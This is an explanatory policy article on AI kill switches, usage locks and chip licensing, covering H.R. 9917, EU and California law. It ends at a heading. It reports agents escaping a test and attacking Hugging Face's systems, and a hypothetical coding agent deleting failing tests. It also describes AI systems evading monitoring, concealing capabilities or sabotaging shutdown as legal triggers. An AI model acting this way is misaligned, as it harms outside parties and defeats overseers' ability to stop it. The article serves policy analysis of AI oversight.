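# External Shutdown and Usage Locks on Deployed AI Systems, and Why Operators Resist Them

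## What shutdown controls and usage locks are

An external shutdown control lets someone other than the operator of an AI system stop it or order others to stop it. A usage lock is a technical or contractual restriction that blocks some or all uses of a system unless an outside party permits them. Journalists and politicians tend to call both "AI kill switches". Interest in them grew sharply in 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of its most capable models from all users. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists three bills on stopping or controlling AI systems, including the AI Kill Switch Act, that members of Congress introduced between July and September.

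The idea of a shutdown control comes from industry. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a briefing from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Sensors measure pressure or temperature, a controller compares the reading with a fixed limit, and valves shut when the reading crosses it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, adds that such a shutdown has to follow a set order. Simply cutting the power to a reactor full of hot material under pressure may release the material all at once.

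Campaigners favor the comparison with industrial equipment. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* criticizes the lack of an emergency off-button for AI like those on factory equipment. But in a plant, the operators control the button. According to Perez, US law leaves emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". A federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. Environmental regulators can sometimes issue their own orders, which last up to sixty days. The industrial precedent therefore supports having a switch much more strongly than it supports giving an outsider control of it.

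### Who can stop what in a hospital

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the organisation that runs or relies on the deployed system, and the lock-holder is whoever can trigger the shutdown or withhold permission. European law similarly distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", although a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can replace the developer as the provider.

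Stanford Medicine is an operator. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gives staff access to 18 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek inside its own secure cloud. In September 2025 it gave about 7,000 clinicians access to a chat tool inside the patient record. They use it most often to summarise a patient's history.

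A simpler case is a hospital that uses the same sort of tool with only one model behind it. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers its developer or a cloud company controls, and the hospital reaches it over a network. When a doctor asks for a summary, the hospital's program collects the notes, sends them to the model and displays the answer. The hospital can switch off that program at any time, though the model stays available to everyone else. This switch is not an external control, because the operator holds it. The developer can refuse the hospital's requests or retire the model, and the cloud company can close the account. A government may have the legal power to order either of them to do so. Any of these parties can be the lock-holder, and the hospital cannot keep the model running against their wishes.

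Stanford is better placed because its system can route work to a different model. Its staff already rerun their tests whenever a developer updates or retires a model.

How much harm a shutdown would do depends on what the AI is used for. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) ranks hospital uses by the harm a failure could do: email autocomplete at the bottom, automated dosing recommendations and triage near the top, and AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps above those. Much current use is less critical. *Ambient AI* tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, had reached nearly two-thirds of US hospitals on the Epic record system, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). A hospital may also depend on a lock-holder it doesn't know about because, as the Council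 warns, hospitals often cannot see which AI components their suppliers have bought from other companies.

### Four designs

Ordering a developer to restrict or shut down a model requires no new device, but the order must have legal force and the developer must be able to comply. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can carry out such an order only as precisely as its own controls allow. The American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

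A remote switch is a technical means of stopping a system from a distance. OpenAI adopted a procedure of this kind after some of its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into another company's systems in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor alerts staff to behaviour that looks dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a more precise control that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. This control is internal because the customer operates it, but it would become external if the vendor or a regulator could use it too.

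A time-limited permission reverses the default, so the system stops unless someone keeps renewing the permission. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed by Hall for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, imagines a data-centre chip that operates only if it receives a message "from the authorities" every minute. Proposed chip licences work the same way, usually with longer intervals. Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon until a higher authority releases the code, are an older, similar control, but they require permission only once.

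The remaining design leaves the system running but rules out particular uses, by contract or by technical limits. Anthropic's usage policies, which customers accept by contract, forbid using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If an operator breaks the contract, the developer can respond only after the fact, by suing or by cutting off supply if it still has the means. Technical limits take effect immediately. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests or place a filter in front of it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, where filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

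These designs behave differently when they break. Some fail closed, which means the system stops working when the lock breaks. A gas boiler with a faulty flame sensor, for example, shuts its gas valve even if the burner is fine. Others fail open, like a magnetic lock on an office door that releases in a power cut so people can still walk through. A permission that lapses fails closed, because the system stops if the permission isn't renewed. A remote switch fails open unless its designers build in a safeguard. Stephen Bigelow, in a guide for TechTarget, warns that a network fault can block the stop command and leave a malfunctioning agent running. He recommends that the agent switch to a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with its controller.

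That recommendation is close to standard practice in refineries, where a lost signal commonly sends the plant to its safe state. It is harder to follow where no safe state exists without the machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of driving, where another system has to take over after a shutdown. A ventilator presents the same difficulty. Failing closed also increases the damage from a false trigger, which is an unwarranted shutdown or refusal caused by error, attack or bad judgement.

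### The levels at which a system can be stopped

A model produces only output. When it "sends" an email, a separate program reads that output and sends the email using its own passwords and digital keys. Perez rightly emphasizes this distinction, because the program is ordinary software and ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model writes. The program and the model depend on servers, chips, cables and electricity, and someone can intervene at each of these. Feldgoise and colleagues call these intervention levels, and call the party with technical control of each level its "intervention owner", who may not be the developer.

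| Level | Who usually holds the switch | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity company or owner of the data centre | Every machine on that supply |
| Chip | Owner of the data centre; under proposed licences, a chip maker or regulator | Other work on the same chip, or on every chip whose licence runs out |
| Data centre | Its owner, often a cloud company | The work of all customers in the building |
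| Network | Internet or cloud company; the hospital, for its own connections | Anything from one address's traffic to all traffic between many addresses |
| Hosting service | Cloud company or developer that serves the model | One customer's access, or every customer's |
| Model | Developer | The work of every operator that relies on the developer's running copy |
| Agent's credentials and tools | The hospital, or the supplier of a tool | Other programs that share the same key or tool |

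Most of the switches the hospital itself controls are narrow. The broad switches, which would stop the most unrelated work, belong to parties that know little about what the hospital is doing at the time. Breadth also varies within a level. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an intervention on infrastructure can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

Even a broad stop may be incomplete. If an agent at the hospital has already ordered a drug, cutting power to the model does not cancel the order, and it may corrupt the logs that would show who placed it. If the hospital cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another. Whoever orders a stop has to know where the problem starts, the least disruptive way to end it, and whom to call. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a shutdown plan must identify the functions that have to continue by independent means. For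 a hospital, that might be as simple as having a doctor who still knows how to write the notes without the AI, but someone has to arrange it beforehand.

### Hosted models, isolated copies and open weights

When a model is hosted, nearly every switch in the table is available to someone, and using one can be easy. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable.

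A developer may be unable to control a copy of its model on a customer's isolated network. The US Defense Department ran Claude on classified networks, disputed Anthropic's limits on its use, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on those networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also had no view of the system and no kill switch for it. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer did not contest the point at a hearing in the same dispute. The lawyer conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the department's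 consent, although an audit was under way. The government said it feared that Anthropic might manipulate future updates before delivering them.

On an isolated network, the operator controls the switches. The developer keeps only the limits it set beforehand (trained refusals, contract terms) and the option of withholding the next version. The operator can also move to another developer's model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

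An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Ordering the developer to shut one down would therefore do almost nothing. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the copies and derivatives under their control. If a hospital runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer cannot shut that copy down. Someone who knows where it is running can still cut off its power, chips, network connection or credentials. Vermeer calls stopping every copy in the world "an almost impossible thing to do".

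### Loss of control and loss of authority

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developer and operator neither intend nor can stop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was an example. During an internal test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

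Loss of authority happens between people, when a lock-holder takes the final say over a system from its operator. The system may still be working perfectly. In June 2026 the government justified its order by citing a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's models. It did not allege that the models had escaped anyone's control, but any operator that had built its work on them still lost access to them.

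An external switch protects against loss of control, but the operator gives up some authority over its system. A hospital should want such a switch only if it fears a runaway agent more than a mistaken regulator. There are four main views on who should hold it. Some advocates, including ControlAI, want a public authority to be able to shut down several companies' systems at once in an emergency. Others would build the lock into chips and models, so that a system does not run without valid permission, even if the company in charge of it doesn't cooperate. A third group would leave the switch with the developer, which knows the model best and often controls the servers already. Operators who refuse outside control, armies above all, believe that whoever is responsible for the work must make the final decision on whether the system runs and what it does.

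## The case for a shutdown power held by government

Supporters of a government shutdown power often begin with a gap in American law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, complains that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models "can actually shut a system down" when it malfunctions or escapes human control. His statement appears in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the press release for the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in July 2026. Developers of hosted models can usually stop them, as Anthropic showed in June, but a developer that let this ability lapse would not break any American rule.

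A runaway system also tends to harm people who had no part in running it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, they attacked Hugging Face, which had no say in the test and no switch to stop the agents. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies can suffer from other companies' autonomous AI. A developer that shuts its system down bears most of the losses itself, in sales and customer goodwill, but outsiders bear part of the damage if it keeps the system running. The developer therefore has a reason to wait longer before shutting it down than outsiders would like.

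AI companies also have a conflict of interest when they regulate themselves. California Governor Gavin Newsom accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving AI regulation to the companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hiring outside auditors only partly solves the problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

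Of these arguments, only the harm to outsiders and the conflict of interest are reasons to let someone other than the developer shut a system down, and even then that could be a court or an independent agency. The gap in the law is a reason to make developers build a shutdown mechanism and keep it working. So is the slogan of Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Rep. Ted Lieu's office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but a voter could support that and still prefer that the developer decide when to use it.

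The best argument for a statute may be that the government will act with or without one. Lieu's office complains that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Claude models. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" instead. People who distrust the government have as much reason to want such a law as people who trust it, since a law can limit a power as well as grant one. Whether this bill would limit the government's power depends on its wording.

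### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions: it operates such a system or a product that contains one, it offers the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

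Bhargava reads this as covering the big developers and the companies that build products directly on their models. It would not cover a hospital that only uses such a product, a company in its first year of sales, or a laboratory that built a powerful model but kept it entirely to itself. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, but it has no exemption for military use, so an order could in principle cut off a hosted model that the armed forces rely on.

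The dollar thresholds could change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities and its relevance to national security. A later Secretary could therefore widen or narrow the law considerably without going back to Congress.

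Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop "inference", which is the running of the model to produce output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The grounds for suspending an account include a risk that the user will break the law or the developer's terms of service. The terms of service are an odd inclusion because they are private rules that the developer writes and can change, and the bill lets either the Secretary or the company identify the offending account.

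The bill requires the Secretary only to *consider* mandating gentler measures, through a graduated system in which a company could slow the model down, cut its computing power, disable one capability, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The text leaves the decision to the Secretary, although Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement and the graduated framework as something the bill establishes. A hospital would probably care most about the fallback to an earlier version, which developers would have to provide only if the Secretary required it.

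The timetable is also a little awkward, because developers could have to comply with the binding rule on shutdown capability three months before they see the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. The rule is due 90 days after enactment, and the standards are due after 180.

### What counts as an incident, and who decides

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds: sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down; unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", which has its own definition. The sabotage clause does not specify a saboteur, so it would seem to cover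 an employee who blocked a lawful shutdown as well as a model that did.

A company has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. The law firm briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) ties this report to the use of a shutdown capability, but under the text the company must report the incident whether or not it shut anything down. Fifteen days is slow for an emergency power, because an agent could do a great deal before the only official able to order a stop learned of it. California's advisers have recommended cutting that state's reporting window for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

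The Secretary decides, and acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber defence arm. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but can issue the order without their agreement or a judge's prior approval.

Under the text as introduced, the Secretary could issue an order while the developer was successfully containing the problem, or even after the developer had contained it. Some commentary describes the order as a last resort, available only once the developer's own controls have failed, but the text has no such condition. The requirement that any action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" would make a total shutdown hard to defend in that case, but it would not stop the Secretary from intervening.

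The emergency power requires an incident that has already happened, but supporters also sometimes make it sound wider than that. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Credible risk appears in the bill's passage on graduated measures that the Secretary has to consider. In practice, requiring an incident may not limit the Secretary much, because most of the listed incidents involve no harm to anyone.

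### From order to courtroom

Suppose the Secretary issues a shutdown order to a model's developer at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The bill would produce roughly this sequence if the developer used all the time it had.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The order takes effect. As soon as practicable, the developer must preserve the model's weights and usage data, notify operators and users, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies this by audit or inspection. |
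| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The 48 hours for asking the Secretary to reconsider run out. A petition does not stay the order, so the model remains off. |
| The following Monday | The Secretary's five days to reply run out. If no reply has come, silence counts as refusal. |
| Day 60, a Friday | The deadline passes for seeking review in the federal appeals court in Washington. |

The developer can go to court without waiting for the Secretary's answer, and a sensible one would file on the first day. But the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Unlike an environmental regulator's order, an order under the bill does not expire after a fixed period, so it could stand indefinitely if nobody challenged it. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that either.

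After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions. At that rate, a company at the bill's revenue threshold would owe a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. Other violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary would have to consider the company's culpability, record and good faith, and whether it came forward voluntarily. A company that corrected a trivial violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not be in violation. The Secretary could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

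This procedure protects operators much less than it protects developers. The developer has to tell the hospital about the order only "to the extent practicable", and doesn't have to do so in advance. Only the covered entity can petition or seek review, so a hospital that lost its system to a false trigger would depend on the developer to challenge the order. The proportionality test also offers the hospital little protection, because it compares the order with the incident and leaves out the damage the shutdown itself might do. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rule on shutdown capability.

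### Where the drafting is weak

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) criticise proposals of this kind in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They acknowledge the public alarm behind the proposals, noting that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But they argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified.

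Lieu, one of the sponsors, had answered in July that the bill would supply the clear process officials lacked, and his office promised a response that would "match the severity of the incident". This is a good answer on who orders a shutdown, since H.R. 9917 names the official and the people to consult. It is weaker on what gets shut off, because that depends heavily on a graduated framework that the Secretary may not adopt. Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about when a shutdown is justified applies fairly well to the bill.

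The problem lies in the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a covered system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives examples, such as a system that subverts its own monitoring, changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to these and sets no threshold of harm or danger. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, added the element of risk when paraphrasing the definition for Reuters as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend.

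A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a program that keeps failing its tests, and the agent might delete the tests. It has then pursued a clean test report instead of a working program, a goal that neither its developer nor the programmer wanted. Anyone can stop the agent by closing a window. Yet under a literal reading of the definition, this is a loss-of-control scenario, so the developer must report it to the department and the Secretary has grounds for an order.

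The sponsors could reasonably defend the law's broad scope. If the law applied only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the government could not act against an escaped agent before it caused that much harm. Some earlier trigger is necessary. But it could still require a serious risk of harm, as Rozen's paraphrase does, which would exclude the coding agent.

The word "or" is also ambiguous. When an operator uses a model for a purpose its developer forbids, only the operator intends the goal. If the phrase means a goal that neither of them intended, the case does not concern the Secretary. If it means a goal that at least one of them did not intend, a dispute over a usage policy becomes a loss-of-control scenario and the government can step in. The bill does not define "operator", which makes the question harder to settle. Lieu's office presents the bill as a remedy for the problem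 with the Claude models in June, but under the narrower reading that problem is not obviously an incident, because a model that helps a hacker who has got past its safeguards is pursuing the goal its user gave it.

### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu's office also presents the bill as a remedy for the OpenAI incident in July, but the bill may not cover that incident. It counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and its definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they got out.

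A government lawyer would argue that the AI systems were no longer in a test once they reached the open internet. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment. The test was structured, and it was still running. The government's reading seems better, because the alternative would excuse any disaster that started in a laboratory, but the question should be settled before a disaster happens.

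There is a good reason to exclude tests from incident reporting. Developers run them to provoke bad behaviour, and might run fewer if they had to report every success. A better exclusion would cover only conduct that stays inside the test environment. California's proposals come closer to addressing the problem of models escaping. The Governor of California cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments, and recommends independent safety testing during training and development as well as after deployment.

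### Developers that only release open weights

A developer that publishes its weights for download, and sells no access to a running copy, appears to fall outside the bill because it does not offer the technology through a programmatic interface or a hosted service. A download page also seems a poor fit for "other similar mechanism", since both listed examples involve a running system that answers requests. Many such developers would also fall below the revenue threshold.

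The exclusion may not last. When the Secretary updates the definitions, the factors to weigh include "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The existing wording would already cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open-weight model, and that company could carry out an order.

A covered developer that both runs its model as a service and publishes the weights is in the most uncomfortable position, because it must maintain the ability to "shut down such technology" but cannot reach the copies others have downloaded. H.R. 9917 has no limit like the one in California's S.B. 1047, and it needs one unless its sponsors intend to discourage open release altogether.

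### Laws and proposals elsewhere

European Union law already covers the subject in two quite different ways. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. That person normally works for the operator, so this is an internal control. The mention of a safe state is a useful detail that the American bill lacks.

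The European Commission holds the external power over general-purpose models and has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The power does not depend on the provider's revenue or on an incident, and it covers downloadable models. It is a market regulator's power, though. The Commission may open a dialogue with the provider before requesting anything, and the Act sets no deadlines like the 48-hour and five-day ones in the American bill.

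California has moved towards a shutdown power in stages. Two years after vetoing S.B. 1047, Governor Newsom revived parts of it in an executive order on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named the four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and technical systems for governing AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

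The recommendations, which appeared on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, a condition that H.R. 9917 lacks. Developers of large systems would also have to prove that they can shut their models down. This addresses Steinhauser's complaint more directly than the federal bill does, because H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain that ability but not to prove it before an emergency.

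The definition of an emergency is still unsettled. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a risk-management site, objects that the California term relies on judgment and specifies nothing measurable. It makes the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on 19 November and which would allow officials to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The criticism is fair, but the case of the coding agent shows that a long definition can be worse than a vague one. Under the Act's vague wording, officials would at least struggle to describe deleted tests as a serious and immediate danger.

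Several other proposals are before Congress. Feldgoise and colleagues point to S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, both of which seek to require kill switches. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require developers of advanced systems to install the button, according to Mark's *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). In September Kennedy sought to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. The Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), but did not defeat the bill itself.

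A federal law might also undo California's. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give Washington this power and would override state AI laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would instead let states adopt stronger protections. The White House favours light regulation, and Bhargava expects considerable friction over any federal AI bill that does not match the administration's priorities.

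None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. KTRH's *Does AI Need A Kill Switch?* (2026) reported in August that Lieu was pushing for H.R. 9917 to pass before the end of the year. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

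## The case for locks built into chips and models

A shutdown order works only if the company that receives it obeys. H.R. 9917 relies on fines, which mean little to a company abroad or to a criminal whom the government can't find. Some advocates would therefore build the lock into the chips running an AI system, so that the chips stop unless an outsider keeps approving them. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose the most ambitious version, in which chips run a program only if it carries a mathematical proof that it follows set rules. Companies would comply "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because the hardware made it physically impossible to break the rules.

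Nobody can build that for today's models. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for such proofs, and they expect most of the proven systems to be other kinds of programs. Later, more modest designs have the chip check for a signed permission, which it can do regardless of what program it is running.

A lock built into the chip would work where other shutdown methods don't. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, but the customer can move to a provider in a country with laxer rules, and a customer with its own machines doesn't need a provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware controls, describes both gaps. Even a downloaded copy of an open-weight model has to run on a chip, so if a hospital runs one on its own machines, a chip lock could let an outsider stop it without first locating the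 machines.

### How a chip licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a detailed design. It scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Every block controls some circuitry that the chip cannot do without, such as part of the logic for addition, and keeps a counter of how much more work it will allow. A renewal has four steps:

1. The block generates a long random number and sends it to the lock-holder, probably through the chip's owner.
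2. If the lock-holder approves, it signs that number with a private key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its counter.
4. Each operation takes one off the counter. At zero the block halts its circuitry, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

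The owner cannot use a licence twice, because each renewal has a different random number. The public key can check signatures but cannot produce them, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no key that could forge a licence. To unlock the chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

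The counter returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so even a brief power cut would leave a hospital's chips waiting for new licences. The counter also measures work instead of time, so a chip that is on but idle uses up none of its permission. A lock-holder who stops renewing licences therefore cannot say exactly when a lightly used chip will stop.

Petrie rejects the idea of sending the chip a signal to stop, though it may seem simpler, because no signal can reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A licence would still expire on such a chip.

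The lock could also sit in firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and manages its basic functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip needs a way to verify its firmware, a way to stop anyone reinstalling an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. The H100 appears to have all of these, so existing chips might support the scheme within a year. But an attacker has to break fewer places to defeat a firmware lock, so Petrie moved the lock into the circuits. This makes it stronger, but a manufacturer cannot add circuits to chips it has already sold.

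### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence allows a quicker stop but raises the risk of a false trigger. Suppose chips run continuously, each renews only when its licence expires, and the expiry dates are evenly spread.

If a lock-holder stops renewing 30-day licences, chips stop after 15 days on average, and the last one stops after 30. If the renewal service breaks down for three days, the 10% of chips whose licences expire in that time are wrongly stopped. With one-day licences, the lock-holder can stop all the chips within a day, but the same breakdown also stops all of them.

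Under 30-day licences, the affected chips are off for a day and a half on average, so the breakdown prevents 5% of the computing that all the chips would have done in those three days. Under one-day licences, the average chip runs for half a day and then sits idle for two and a half days, so the breakdown prevents 83%.

Renewing early helps because a chip that renews a four-day licence every day always has between three and four days left.

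| Licence | Average time to stop a chip | Time to stop the last chip | Chips that a three-day breakdown stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed at expiry | 15 days | 30 days | 10% |
| One day, renewed at expiry | 12 hours | One day | All |
| Four days, renewed daily | Three and a half days | Four days | None |

Renewing licences early does not remove the trade-off, because a chip that receives no licence cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken network. A reserve that keeps a hospital's system running through a three-day breakdown would also let a runaway system run for three days after a refusal. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. This approach would protect reasonably well against breakdowns, but it would end an emergency far more slowly than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents.

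A designer could add a signed stop command that reaches connected chips at once, and let the licences on the rest expire. But an owner could block the command by unplugging a cable, so it would be no more reliable than any other remote switch. Chip licences are therefore much better suited to stolen chips, or to a company that defies an order for weeks, than to a system that must be stopped within hours. If an agent is breaking into another company's servers, phoning a cooperative developer is better than waiting for a licence to expire.

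### Checking what a chip runs and where it is

To decide whether to renew a licence, the lock-holder needs to know something about how the owner is using the chip, and remote attestation provides part of that information. The chip leaves the factory with its own private key. When it starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The lock-holder sends a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint, and the lock-holder compares the signed fingerprint with a list of approved software.

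Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce signed reports of this kind. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wants to use similar cryptographic challenges to confirm that chips are still in the data centres where they belong, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025).

Attestation identifies the software but reveals little about its behaviour. The attestation report is the same whether an approved model is summarising a patient's history or attacking another company, so someone still has to notice the attack and decide to withhold the next licence.

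Smuggling is the main reason for interest in location checks. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who also worked on CSET's briefing about kill switches, about ways to find such chips. Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

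Feldgoise and two colleagues compared ping-based checks with GPS and other geolocation, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four of their criteria of verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In the more than 10 million scenarios they then simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still says that pings have "serious limitations" and recommends inspections as a supplement.

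A location check only gives investigators a lead, but it becomes part of a lock if someone acts on the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which the lock-holder withholds the licence from any chip found in the wrong country.

### Requiring several signatures

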